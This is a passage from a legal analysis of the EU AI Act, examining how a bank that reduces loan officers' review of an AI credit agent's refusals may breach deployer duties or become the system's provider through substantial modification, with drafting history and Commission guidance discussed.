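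These objections show that Change D doesn't affect the agent's high-risk status, which nobody disputes. They are weaker on whether it changes the purpose, because Article 3(23) defines substantial modification by reference to the purpose for which the provider assessed the system, and that can be narrower than a use listed in Annex III. Change D probably changes the purpose if the vendor's materials consistently leave the decision to an officer, but probably doesn't if they allow automatic refusals. A changed purpose alone would not make the bank the provider, because Article 3(23) also requires a change to the system.

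Change B, in which officers review 1 refusal in 20, is hard to classify for similar reasons. It would be arbitrary to find a new purpose when the agent decides every refusal but not when it decides 95% of them. The vendor's autonomy setting is a better basis for distinguishing the two changes. If the documentation presents sampling as suitable for refusals, the vendor intended the agent to decide some refusals alone, and the bank has not changed the purpose by using the setting.

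Change A keeps an officer in charge of every refusal, although the officer has only 54 seconds for the review. The intended purpose stays the same unless the review has become so superficial that the agent in effect decides.

### Systems that are exempt because they do little

Dropping a human review can have a more direct effect on systems that belong to a listed area but escape high-risk status. Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt such a system if it meets at least one of four conditions:

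- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for instance by flagging contradictions in a finished text.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, or for decisions that break the pattern, and is not meant to replace or influence a finished human assessment without proper human review.
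- It performs a preparatory task, such as finding the legal provisions that a caseworker needs for a benefits claim.

These examples are based on draft guidelines in which the European Commission says all four conditions must be interpreted narrowly. The conditions are meant to exempt only systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The provider judges this itself, documents its assessment before the sale and registers the system in an EU database.

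Among the Act's conditions for exemption, only point (c), on decision patterns, mentions human review. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), a law firm's summary, instead attaches "meaningful human review" to preparatory tasks. The difference matters because, according to the European Commission, a provider cannot exempt a system merely by adding a requirement for human involvement. Such involvement can only help to show that the system's task is procedural or preparatory, or that the system improves work already done. For example, a tool that recommends refusing a claim is not preparatory just because someone signs off on the refusal.

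For systems that detect decision patterns, the Commission explains that "proper" review must be meaningful and comprehensive. The reviewer must consider the system's finding together with the facts behind the original assessment. The system should therefore flag the discrepancy and give information about it. With such a review, the finding may lead the reviewer to replace the original assessment.

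### How an exempt system becomes high-risk

Suppose a city's caseworkers decide every claim for housing benefit. Afterwards a checking tool compares their decisions with earlier ones and flags about 200 a month in which a caseworker seems to have applied the rules differently. It makes no prediction or judgment about the claimants or the staff. A senior caseworker rereads each flagged file and decides whether to correct the decision. The Commission's draft guidelines give a similar example as a possible case for exemption.

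The city then runs short of staff and lets the tool correct the 200 decisions by itself. The legal consequences follow in stages:

1. **Before the change,** the tool is exempt, so the high-risk duties of providers and deployers do not apply to it. The city has no duty under Article 26 to follow the vendor's instructions or to assign competent overseers.
2. **The exemption for checking patterns ends.** Without the senior caseworker, the tool replaces finished human assessments with no proper human review.
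3. **No other condition takes its place.** Changing who receives money is more than a narrow procedural task. It is also more than an improvement, which according to the draft should not alter anyone's legal or economic position. And a correction comes after the assessment, so it can't be preparatory.
4. **The new use is a listed one.** Point 5(a) of Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and to grant, reduce or revoke them.
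5. **Article 25(1)(c) applies.** The vendor intended a tool that informs a reviewer, and the city now uses it to decide claims. It has modified the intended purpose so that the tool becomes high-risk, which makes the city its provider.

The city changes the system's intended purpose on either reading of that term. On the broad reading, it has dropped a condition of use, and on the narrow one, it has turned a tool for checking decisions into a tool for making them. A city that removes a single review can therefore go from having no high-risk duties to having a provider's duties, without first having the deployer's duties that restrain the bank.

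The outcome is less certain if the city keeps the review but makes it less thorough. If the senior caseworker has only 20 seconds for each file and accepts nearly every correction, the review is hardly meaningful and comprehensive. But the city could say that it still intends a person to decide and so has not modified the purpose. DLA Piper, writing about recruitment tools, suggests that "material influence" may have to be judged by how organisations actually use a system, which would count against the city. But the European Commission ties classification to the use that the provider intends before the sale and does not require actual use. An authority would have the best case if it could show that the city knew the review had become a formality.

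Removing the person between two AI systems can also connect them. If several AI systems together materially influence an individual decision, the Commission assesses them as one system and disregards any exemption for the individual systems. It applies the same principle to agentic systems that work through linked actions. Suppose a city uses one tool to flag unusual benefit decisions and another to recalculate payments, with a caseworker between them. If the city feeds the flags straight into the recalculation, it can no longer rely on the first tool's exemption.

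Article 25(1)(c) doesn't apply if the exemption was wrong from the start. If the vendor had advertised automatic corrections, the tool would have been high-risk when the city bought it, and the vendor would have been responsible for the error. Under Article 80, the market surveillance authority can require the vendor to bring the system into compliance, and can penalize the vendor if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

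### Why profiling systems never had the exemption

The bank can't lose the exemption in Article 6(3), because its agent profiles applicants and therefore never qualified. According to the European Commission, profiling has three elements: the processing is automated, it uses personal data, and it aims to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their economic situation, reliability or performance at work. Sorting people by age or sex is not necessarily profiling, because it may not involve any prediction or judgment about them.

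Article 25(1)(c) applies only to systems that were not classified as high-risk, so it can't make the bank a provider, whatever the bank does with its loan officers. A changed purpose matters for the bank only as part of a substantial modification.

The profiling rule can also apply to tools that check human decisions. One of the Commission's examples is a recruitment tool that looks for departures from past hiring decisions and also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The tool profiles the recruiters, so it can't be exempt. If the city's tool rated individual caseworkers in the same way, it would have been high-risk from the first day, so the city would already have had a deployer's duties, including the duty to keep the senior caseworker's review if the instructions required it.

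## When the system is substantially modified and the deployer becomes its provider

The bank's agent was already high-risk when the vendor sold it, so the bank can become its provider in only two ways. One is to put its own name or trademark on the agent (Article 25(1)(a)), which has nothing to do with oversight. The other is to make a "substantial modification" that leaves the agent high-risk (Article 25(1)(b)). None of the bank's changes affects the agent's high-risk status, so the bank becomes the provider under Article 25(1)(b) if any of them is a substantial modification.

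### The test in Article 3(23)

Article 3(23), which Osborne Clarke reproduces in its text of the amended Act, packs four conditions into one long sentence:

1. There is "a change to an AI system".
2. The change comes after someone has placed the system on the market or put it into service.
3. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in its initial conformity assessment.
4. The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

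A change must meet all four conditions. It meets the fourth if it affects either the system's compliance or its purpose. For the bank, the effect on compliance matters more, because most of its changes don't alter the agent's purpose.

The timing condition is met even if the bank's engineers remove the approval step during installation, before the agent has processed any applications, because the vendor placed the agent on the market when it first supplied it in the EU. If the vendor had sold the agent without that step, there would have been no change, and the vendor would have had to show that the agent complied without it.

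### Whether cutting reviewers changes the system

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a "machine-based system", so the bank's loan officers are not part of it. If the bank moves half of them to another department, the software runs as before. The examples in the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 128*, a page on the European Commission's help site, are also technical, namely a change of operating system or of software architecture. The bank's freedom under Article 26(3) to organise its own staff would also mean little if a reorganisation could make it a provider.

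On the other side, one could argue that the vendor assessed the agent and the reviewers together, because it declared the agent compliant on the assumption that officers would review every refusal. Recital 128 gives this view some support, since it covers any change "which may affect the compliance of a high-risk AI system" without requiring that the change be made to the system itself.

CERRE also treats human oversight as something whose modification can matter. Its paper of June 2026, by the information systems professor Daniel Schnurr, proposes that official guidance should sort changes into four layers:

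- the AI model, for example fine-tuning it on different data;
- the system around the model, such as new external tools or a revised system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives);
- safeguards, such as input and output filters or safety thresholds;
- organisation and accountability, including modified human oversight arrangements and transfers of control between provider and deployer.

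A cut in the number of loan officers would fall in the last layer. But CERRE presents the layers as places where a change *may* alter a system's risks and so affect its compliance. It does not explain how a purely organisational change can be a change "to an AI system". If, for example, the vendor rewrote its software so that a branch manager approved refusals instead of a loan officer, that would change both the organisation and the system, but the bank's staff cut changes only the organisation.

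The enacted definition should prevail over the recital, which can help to interpret unclear wording but can't remove the words "to an AI system" from an article. A bank that cuts its human reviewers but doesn't change the software therefore remains a deployer, though probably in breach of Article 26.

This means a deployer can greatly change the risk without becoming the provider. In a summary of its work, *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the think tank CERRE argues that legal obligations should follow "meaningful changes in risk, rather than minor technical adjustments". If the bank tells a clerk to release all 10,000 refusals a month without opening them, the risk changes greatly but the agent stays the same. Yet adding a few lines of code to move the officers' review to another screen changes the agent, with hardly any effect on risk. This mismatch is tolerable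 only because Article 26 already forbids releasing the refusals unopened.

### Scripts and settings

If a script rather than a clerk releases the refusals, the vendor's code is unchanged, so the bank could argue that the script merely uses the agent, as an officer would. EU legislators seem to accept that someone can bypass a safeguard without modifying a system. Recital 12 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), on AI that produces intimate images of people without their consent, refers to circumvention of safeguards "without significant technical modification".

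That recital explains a ban on certain practices, not Article 3(23), and a permanent script is harder to dismiss as outside the system than an occasional trick. Once the bank connects the script to the approval step, the agent and the script together refuse applicants without waiting for a person. An authority could reasonably treat the script as part of the system the bank now runs, much as CERRE counts added tools as system-level changes. The question is unsettled, and the bank takes a risk if it relies on the script being outside the agent.

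Change B raises a similar problem, since the bank only changes a setting that the vendor supplied. CERRE describes a close parallel in one variant of its example of the retailer with a tool for ranking job applicants. The retailer's HR department adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own configuration interface, but adds no data or functions. CERRE observes that the tool's risks may shift although no code or training data has changed, but it leaves open whether this is a substantial modification and asks for guidance.

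The first condition should probably count as met in both cases. After change B, the agent holds back 500 refusals a month and sends out 9,500 by itself, where it used to hold back all 10,000. That is a change in the agent's behaviour, even if it took one click. It would be strange if the same result counted as a change when an engineer coded it but not when a manager selected it from a menu. The vendor's role in supplying the menu matters for the next condition.

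### What "foreseen or planned" means

Article 3(23) refers to what the provider foresaw or planned in its initial conformity assessment. The bank's plans and anything the vendor decides after the sale are irrelevant. If the vendor's sales team says in an email a year later that reviewing 1 refusal in 20 is fine, the email may help prove what the vendor assessed at the start, but it can't add to that assessment.

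The sensible reading is that a change is foreseen in this sense only if the vendor has assessed the system with the change made and found that it still complies. Predicting the change is not enough. The vendor has to consider foreseeable misuse in its risk analysis, so a conscientious vendor will write down that some banks may remove the approval step and that this would be dangerous. If that warning counted as foresight, removing the step would no longer be a substantial modification, and the bank would benefit because the vendor had warned against it. Recital 128 supports this reading for systems that learn, because it excludes from substantial modification only changes that the provider has both determined in advance and assessed.

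A bank can look for evidence in the instructions for use, which must list the changes the vendor had pre-determined when it made the assessment. The technical documentation should contain more, but a deployer has no general right to see it. Article 17(1)(a) also requires the vendor to have procedures for managing modifications, so the vendor should be able to tell the bank what it assessed.

The vendor decides how much its initial assessment covers. CERRE describes this as a strategic choice, because a broad assessment spares customers from reassessing the system later. Suppose, as before, that officers reverse 400 refusals a month under full review. If they review a random 1 in 20, they will reverse about 20, and some 380 applicants will receive a refusal that an officer would have overturned. To include this setting in its assessment, a vendor has to justify those 380 refusals, perhaps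 by limiting the setting to cases in which the agent makes fewer errors. Many vendors will find it easier to require full review and say nothing about other settings.

The existence of a vendor-supplied setting is good evidence that the vendor foresaw customers using it. The vendor designed the setting, described the design in its technical documentation and then examined that documentation as part of the conformity assessment. If the instructions recommend sampling for refusals, the setting counts as foreseen, which settles the question in the bank's favour.

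However, the bank's instructions require full review, which suggests that the vendor assessed the agent on that basis. The vendor needs to have foreseen the bank's specific change, and including a setting that allows it is not enough. The same question arises on a larger scale with agents that have many such settings, each with a range of values.

The vendor may also have fallen short of its own duties under Articles 9 and 14 if it sold a high-risk agent with a control that lets customers switch off most of the review and never assessed the effects of doing so. An authority investigating change B would have good reason to examine the vendor's assessment before deciding that the bank was now the provider.

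### Why systems that learn have their own rule

Article 43(4) of the Act contains an express exception for "high-risk AI systems that continue to learn" after the sale, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 43*. Changes to such a system and its performance are not a substantial modification if the provider pre-determined them at the initial conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

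The rule is limited to learning systems because they change without anyone deciding to change them. Recital 128 describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". If a credit agent adjusted its scoring every night, it would be unclear without a special rule whether each adjustment required a new assessment. The legislators therefore let the provider assess the process of adaptation and its limits once, at the start. Other systems change only when somebody changes them, and the words "not foreseen or planned" in Article 3(23) already exclude changes the provider has planned for from the definition of substantial modification.

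Systems that don't learn can also have planned changes. If only learning systems could have them, the third condition in Article 3(23) would have no effect for most products. The bank can't rely on the exception in Article 43(4) when it moves a setting, because a manager's choice is not learning, but it can still argue under the general definition that the vendor foresaw the setting.

The exception can also matter to the bank if the agent does keep learning, and learns from the officers' reversals. It would receive about 400 corrections a month with full review, and about 20 under change B. If the vendor planned for the agent to learn from a review of every refused file, the agent may now drift in ways the vendor never assessed. CERRE stresses that changes through learning must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. Here a cut in human review would change the system itself, although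 the modification would be hard to prove and hard to date.

The same thing could happen without the setting. If officers under change A have too little time to spot errors, they also send the agent fewer corrections, so a staffing decision would indirectly alter the system. It is doubtful that the bank would "make" the resulting modification, as Article 25(1)(b) requires, because it would only have reduced the feedback the agent receives.

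### When a change affects compliance with Article 14

Removing the approval step affects compliance with Article 14(4)(d), under which overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the agent's output in any particular situation. Without the step, a refusal takes effect at once, so an officer can no longer stop it before the applicant hears of it and can at best correct it later.

What the bank does after the sale can affect whether the system complies with Article 14. Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use, and the definition of substantial modification only makes sense if a system's compliance can change after the sale. This rules out the first of the bank's three possible replies, that Article 14 regulates how the vendor supplies the system and so compliance was settled on the day of the sale.

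Under Article 3(23), a change can be a substantial modification even if the system still complies, because it is enough that compliance "is affected". An agent without an approval step might still comply if the bank organised the reviews in some other way, since Article 14(3) allows built-in measures, deployer-side measures or both. But the vendor showed that the agent complied with the approval step in place. Someone now has to show that it complies without that step, which is the purpose of a new assessment.

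The bank's reply is strongest for the mildest form of change C, in which officers still review every refusal in the bank's own software. If "affected" means "made worse", and the new review is as good as the old one, the change arguably does not affect compliance. The enacted test in Article 3(23) is somewhat stricter than the one in Recital 128, because it requires that a change actually affect compliance, whereas under the recital it is enough that it may. CERRE's suggested criteria would also help the bank. They are whether a change brings new functions with new or greater risks, or *significantly* affects a system's performance or qualities such as bias and robustness.

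CERRE wants routine changes to stay outside the definition because, as a matter of policy, it worries that providers and deployers may stop improving their systems if each improvement could bring another round of compliance work. Apple, Booking.com, Microsoft and the other companies that supported the series or gave input to it have an obvious interest in a narrow definition, although CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for the content. The concern is reasonable for security updates and periodic retraining, but it has little force for a bank that removes a safeguard to save officers' time, since nobody needs to encourage that kind of change.

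Even the mildest form of change C probably affects compliance. Nobody has assessed the bank's replacement software, and an officer's reversal must now get from that software back to the agent before the refusal goes out. The change may also affect record-keeping. Article 12(2)(a) requires a high-risk system's logs to help identify situations that may result in a substantial modification, and some of the relevant entries may be lost when the approval step is removed.

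Thinning is different because, under change A, the approval step works as before and the software still lets an officer stop any refusal. The officer lacks time, but Article 14 requires the vendor to provide a system that *enables* people to intervene, and this one does. So even if a court accepted that staffing is part of the system, change A would probably also fail the fourth condition. The lack of time is a problem under Article 26(2).

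### The bank's changes under the test

All of the changes come after the sale. The remaining conditions give these results:

| Change | Is it a change to the system? | Did the vendor foresee or plan it? | Does it affect compliance? | Does the bank become the provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: every case, but in 54 seconds | No | Irrelevant | Probably not | No |
| B: 1 case in 20, by the vendor's setting | Probably | Only if it assessed the setting for refusals | Yes, if it assessed only full review | Probably, if the vendor assessed only full review |
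| C, with reviews in the bank's own software | Yes | No | Probably | Probably |
| C, with nothing in place of the approval step | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

For change D, in which no officer reviews any refusal, the result depends on how the bank removes the review. If its engineers delete the approval step, the last row of the table applies. If a clerk releases every case without reading it, the bank remains a deployer. If a script releases the cases, the bank's status is uncertain.

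The definition of substantial modification measures how far a system has moved from its assessment, which is only loosely related to how much oversight the bank has lost. The results therefore do not match the harm to applicants. With the mildest form of change C, the bank probably becomes a provider even though every applicant still gets a three-minute review. With change B, 9,500 applicants a month get no review, but the bank may remain a deployer because of what the vendor wrote in a file that the bank has never seen.

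Who becomes the provider also depends on who makes the change. If the vendor removes the approval step at the bank's request, it has modified its own product, so it remains the provider and has to assess the agent again. If the bank hires a software consultancy to do it, the Act leaves some doubt, because Article 25(1) covers any "other third-party" as well as deployers. The bank most naturally counts as making the modification, since it orders the work and runs the result, but a consultancy would be wise to settle this in its contract.

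Gradual change is another weak point. A bank might go from reviewing every case to reviewing 4 in 5, then half, then 1 in 20 after two years, without any single step looking substantial. CERRE suggests that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the Act's implementation, could consider checking periodically whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification, though it concedes that this would add compliance work. The Commission has announced guidelines on substantial modification, which *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists separately from the guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain.

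### What the bank takes on as provider

A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes subject to the provider's duties in Article 16, which has twelve points. Several are formal, such as putting the provider's name and address on the system, affixing the CE marking and registering the system in the EU database. Others involve much more work. The bank would have to:

- ensure that the modified agent meets all the high-risk requirements, including those on training data, accuracy and cybersecurity as well as human oversight;
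- have a quality management system;
- carry out a conformity assessment and draw up a declaration of conformity;
- keep the technical documentation for ten years;
- correct, withdraw or disable the agent if it does not comply, and prove its compliance if an authority asks.

The requirements on training data will be especially hard to meet, because the bank did not train the model and may not know how the vendor did. Under Article 17(4), a financial institution largely fulfils the quality management duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law, but it still needs a risk management system, post-market monitoring and procedures for reporting serious incidents.

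Under Article 43(4), a substantially modified system must undergo a new conformity assessment even if the current deployer continues to use it, so the bank needs one whether or not it plans to sell the agent. Recital 128 treats the modified system as a new one, and Article 16(f) requires the assessment before a system goes into service. The bank should therefore finish the assessment before switching to the modified agent. If it removes the approval step first, it will be running an unassessed high-risk system until the assessment is complete.

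The bank would carry out this assessment itself, as the vendor did before it, because Article 43(2) prescribes this for credit scoring and most other Annex III uses. The Spanish AI supervision agency AESIA (2025) explains in a non-binding guide that the provider is responsible for conformity assessment even if it outsources design or production. So the bank could pay the vendor or a consultancy to test the modified agent, but it would still be responsible for the result.

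The bank also cannot easily pass the provider role back to the vendor by contract. Article 25(1)(a), on companies that put their own brand on a system, allows contracts to allocate the obligations differently, but Article 25(1)(b) has no such wording. The vendor could agree to do the work or reimburse the bank for its costs, but an authority would still treat the bank as the provider.

Becoming the provider also lets the bank decide which oversight measures the modified agent needs and write the instructions for using it, which a deployer cannot do. The vendor's rule that an officer must review every refusal no longer applies to that agent. The bank could conclude that reviewing 1 refusal in 20 is enough, explain why in its technical documentation and declare the agent compliant without seeking anyone's approval. A bank with good engineers might even modify the agent in order to become its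 provider.

Article 14(3) limits what the bank can achieve, because the oversight measures must still be commensurate with the risks. With about 380 wrongful refusals a month going out without human review, the bank would struggle to justify its choice to an authority that asked for the documentation. If it couldn't, it would have to restore a safeguard similar to the one it removed.

A bank that becomes a provider without noticing is in the worst position. It has done none of the work Article 16 requires of providers, and the agent still carries the vendor's CE marking and declaration of conformity, which cover the system as it was before the bank modified it.

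### What the vendor still owes

Once the bank becomes the provider, the vendor is no longer the provider of "that specific AI system" under Article 25(2), meaning the agent that the bank modified. The vendor remains the provider of the same product at other banks that have not modified it.

The vendor must still cooperate closely with the new provider and supply the information, technical access and other assistance that the new provider can reasonably expect, particularly for the conformity assessment. In the European Commission's text with the 2026 amendments, Article 25(2) specifies three forms of help, each where relevant: technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access, including for testing and validation. For the bank, the information about limitations could include the vendor's figures on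 how often the agent wrongly refuses applicants when no one checks its decisions. The vendor can protect its trade secrets and intellectual property, so the two sides are likely to dispute how much of the documentation it must hand over.

An original provider does not have to help the new provider if it has clearly forbidden others to turn its AI system into a high-risk one. The credit vendor can't use this exception, because its agent was high-risk from the start. Instructions that forbid customers to remove the approval step are a different kind of prohibition. The exception could apply to the vendor of the city's benefit-checking tool, which was not high-risk until the city let it correct decisions by itself. If that vendor had clearly ruled out high-risk use, the city would have to carry out its assessment without the vendor's help.

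The exception is clumsily drafted. It disapplies "this paragraph", which taken literally includes the vendor's release. A vendor that forbade high-risk use would then remain the provider of a system that its customer had changed against its wishes. The better reading is that the exception waives only the duties to cooperate and to hand over documentation, since the rest of the sentence mentions only those duties and CERRE also treats the exception as a waiver of cooperation duties. CERRE finds it unclear where a vendor must state the restriction, whether it must back it up with technical safeguards, and whether a vendor that has done so may still owe help under Article 25(4). That paragraph requires suppliers of AI systems, tools and components used in a high-risk system to agree in writing on the help they will give its provider, and it contains no comparable waiver.

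All of this assumes that the vendor knows about the modification. CERRE finds that the Act does not directly require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. The bank would have to ask the vendor for help, but it has no reason to do so if it thinks it is still a deployer. Both companies could then believe for years that the vendor is still the provider.

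## What drafting history, official guidance and draft standards add

The bank's position depends on several points the Act leaves open, such as what "support" for an overseer includes and whether a vendor's setting counts as a planned change. Until a court rules on them, lawyers will look for answers in earlier drafts of the Act, official guidance and technical standards.

### What weight these sources carry

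A court starts with the enacted text. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of the code for general-purpose AI models, lists the common methods of interpretation as the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the provision. It also applies general principles such as *effet utile*, which favours readings that give a provision practical effect. The list does not include drafting history, but the Court of Justice does consult earlier drafts, mainly to confirm a reading or to choose between two that the text allows. A rejected draft can't override the enacted text.

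Commission guidelines don't bind courts either, but they matter to the authorities that enforce the Act. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a note by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, describes even the draft classification guidelines as the most informative benchmark so far for administrative practice. A bank that follows final guidelines will probably avoid trouble with its regulator.

Harmonised standards have a more definite legal effect. European standards organisations write them at the European Commission's request, and the Commission's *General FAQ* describes them as translating legal requirements into technical specifications. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the Official Journal, a system that conforms to the standard has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities must assume it meets the requirements the standard covers unless there is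 evidence that it does not.

Under Article 40, this presumption applies to the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, but not to the deployer's duties in Article 26. The vendor can therefore rely on a harmonised standard for human oversight, but the bank can't use that standard to prove that it gives its officers enough support.

### The 2021 proposal and the leaked draft before it

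The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act called deployers "users". Article 29(1) required users to follow the instructions for a high-risk system. Article 29(2) preserved their discretion in organising their own resources to implement the oversight measures the provider indicated. No article required them to assign competent people to oversight.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, found it somewhat strange that the proposal placed no oversight duty directly on users. A provider willing to take regulatory risk might write instructions that didn't demand rigorous oversight, and a user who followed them would not be liable. They accepted that users' duties to follow the instructions and monitor the system created some liability. People harmed by a system might also be able to rely on those duties when suing under national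 law.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also compared the proposal with a leaked draft dated January 2021. Under that draft, providers had to specify organisational measures for oversight, and users had to follow them. These measures had to ensure that overseers could decide not to use the system or its output "without any reason to fear negative consequences". Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius call the later emphasis on the user's discretion a volte-face. The proposal mentioned overseers' need for competence, training and authority only in its recitals.

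Suppose the bank keeps the three-minute reviews but cuts the bonus of any officer who reverses more than ten refusals a month. The software still lets officers reverse refusals, but they now have a financial reason not to. A passage in the leaked draft, later removed, would have required the vendor to specify measures against such pressure. Under the enacted Act, an authority would have to argue that an officer whom the bank penalises for reversals lacks the "authority" or "support" that Article 26(2) requires.

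### How the deployer's duty changed

Both EU legislative bodies responded to the gap in the proposal. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), a compromise text from November of that year, sets out the member states' position. The European Parliament adopted its own amendments in June 2023.

| Version | Who oversees the system | Whether the deployer must carry out oversight |
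|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | No rule in the articles | Only by following the instructions |
| Council, 2022 | People with "the necessary competence, training and authority" | Must "implement human oversight" on the basis of the instructions |
| Parliament, 2023 | People who are "competent, properly qualified and trained" and have "the necessary resources" | Must "implement human oversight according to the requirements laid down in this Regulation" |
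| Enacted Article 26 | People with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" | Must take measures to follow the instructions, with no separate duty to implement oversight |

The enacted Article 26(2) is essentially the Council's sentence with "as well as the necessary support" added. Those words were probably included to meet Parliament's demand for resources, since the Council's text had nothing similar. This modestly strengthens the view that "support" includes time.

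The bank could draw the opposite conclusion, because Parliament wanted overseers to have enough resources "to ensure the effective supervision of the AI system", and the negotiators chose a vaguer word without mentioning effectiveness. They settled the final text partly in closed negotiations, which Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe as "informal back-room compromise", so the drafts show what changed but not why. The safest inference is that the legislators wanted deployers to give overseers more than training and formal power, but didn't specify how much more. This supports a case against a bank that allows 54 seconds for a file that takes three minutes to understand, but it doesn't establish that two minutes would be too little.

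It is harder to explain why the enacted Article 26 has no duty to "implement human oversight", because both the Council and Parliament wanted those words. Gardhouse and colleagues, who doubt that deployers must maintain oversight, could treat the omission as evidence that the legislators decided against such a duty. But the negotiators may have found it redundant, because deployers already had to follow the instructions and Article 26(3) still refers to implementing the oversight measures that the provider indicates.

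The two drafts also set different standards for deployers. The Council tied the standard to the provider's instructions, whereas Parliament tied it to the Act itself. Under Parliament's version, a bank with lax instructions would still have had to meet the Act's own oversight requirements. Because the legislators didn't adopt that version, it is hard to argue, even from *effet utile*, that a bank must now do more than its instructions and Article 26(2) require.

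None of this helps a bank whose instructions for use require review of every refusal, because every version of the Act since 2021 has required deployers to follow the instructions. The Commission had written that users "shall use" systems in accordance with the instructions. Parliament changed this to a duty to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to ensure such use, and the enacted Act keeps that wording. It gives a bank more leeway when a single officer is careless, but not when the bank decides to stop the reviews.

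The Council's version put the duty to implement human oversight in the same paragraph as the duty to monitor. Under that paragraph, financial institutions would have fulfilled "the monitoring obligation" by following their sector's governance rules, so a bank might have argued that following those rules also fulfilled its oversight duty. The enacted Act avoids this argument by putting the assignment of overseers in a separate paragraph.

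### A changed purpose used to be enough

The drafts are clearer on when a deployer becomes the provider. Under Article 28(1)(b) of the 2021 proposal, anyone who modified the intended purpose of a high-risk system already on the market became its provider, even if they did not change the system itself. Parliament replaced this rule with one about substantial modifications that leave the system high-risk, and the enacted Article 25(1)(b) takes the same approach.

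The difference matters for change D, in which refusals take effect without human review. Suppose the bank tells a clerk to release every case unread. If this turns a tool that recommends refusals into one that decides them, the bank would have become the provider under the 2021 proposal, but under the enacted Act it remains a deployer because the software has not changed.

This inference is stronger than the one about "implement human oversight", because the legislators evidently knew how to write a rule based on purpose alone. They kept one in Article 25(1)(c) for systems that were not high-risk before. Parliament had wanted to require a substantial modification there too. Under Parliament's version, the city that lets its benefit-checking tool correct decisions by itself could have argued that it had only changed how it used the tool, but that argument is irrelevant under the enacted wording.

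### Which Commission guidelines exist

The Commission promised a series of guidelines for 2026, some of which would address the bank's situation directly. Interoperable Europe's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act through clear guidance* (2026), a notice on an EU website, presented the programme in January as a response to requests for legal clarity. The position in early December is as follows:

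| Subject | What it could settle for the bank | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of providers and deployers | How far the bank may organise reviews as it likes, and what "support" means | Apparently not published |
| Responsibilities along the value chain | When the bank becomes the provider, and what help the vendor then owes | Apparently not published |
| Substantial modification | Whether using a vendor's setting can count | Apparently not published |
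| Impact assessment template | How the bank must describe its oversight | Draft of 16 November 2026 |
| Classification of high-risk systems | Little, since the agent is clearly high-risk | Draft of 19 May 2026 |
| Transparency under Article 50 | Nothing about oversight | Final, published on 20 July 2026 |

The final text in the last row is the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The Commission probably finished it first because those obligations began to apply on 2 August 2026, well before the duties for high-risk systems. The Commission has also issued guidelines on prohibited practices and on the definition of an AI system.

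In June, CERRE reported that the AI Office was still developing the guidelines on the value chain and on substantial modification. Vendors are already designing the products they will sell when the high-risk duties start in December 2027. If a vendor is deciding now whether to offer a setting for reviewing 1 refusal in 20, it has no official guidance on whether customers who use that setting could become providers.

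### The draft form for impact assessments

Parliament's 2023 text would have required almost every deployer of an Annex III system to assess its impact on fundamental rights. Deployers would have had to describe their own governance system, "including human oversight, complaint-handling and redress". A deployer that could not identify a detailed plan to mitigate the risks would have had to refrain from using the system. The enacted Article 27 covers fewer deployers and contains no such bar. It requires deployers to describe how they implement oversight "according to the instructions for use", so here too the provider's instructions are the reference point.

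The Commission's draft template for the Article 27 assessment is a questionnaire. The Commission says it follows the structure of Article 27(1), so the bank has to describe how it carries out the oversight measures in the vendor's instructions. The AI Office developed the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights and plans to offer the final version as an automated tool. A draft explanatory notice covers matters such as when to carry out the assessment and how it relates to the provider's obligations.

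A description of oversight can be accurate without showing how little oversight there is. "Loan officers review proposed refusals before they take effect" would pass as a description of the bank's full review, a 54-second review, and perhaps a review of 1 case in 20. Article 27(1) doesn't require the bank to give the share of cases reviewed or the time per case. With those figures, an authority could compare the bank's original answer with its later practice, and the bank would find it harder to overlook a gradual decline in oversight. The Commission is also recruiting deployers to try the draft on their own systems, which should show how much detail deployers give.

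### What the Spanish guide expects of deployers

The Spanish agency AESIA (2025) has published a non-binding guide to Article 14. It wrote the guide as part of Spain's pilot sandbox, a programme in which companies try out the new rules with the help of authorities. The December 2025 version predates the Digital Omnibus.

AESIA's guide summarises Article 14(3) as meaning that the provider must supply measures that make human monitoring easier and the deployer "must implement them". Gardhouse and colleagues can't find this deployer duty in the Act. AESIA derives it from an article that binds providers, without arguing for that reading, so the guide is better evidence of what a Spanish authority may expect than of what the law requires.

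AESIA also expects deployers to adapt the provider's governance model to their own organisation, train the people involved and test whether they have learned the material. One proposed test is a "forced error" mode, which makes the system produce some wrong outputs so that the deployer can see whether its staff notice. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, because a planted error could cause harm in production.

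The bank could use such a test to judge change A, in which officers review every case in 54 seconds. Suppose the vendor plants 20 wrongful refusals among 200 test files. If officers find 16 of them when they spend three minutes per file but only 5 when they spend 54 seconds, the bank has good evidence that the faster review doesn't work. If they find 16 at both speeds, the bank can use the result to defend the change.

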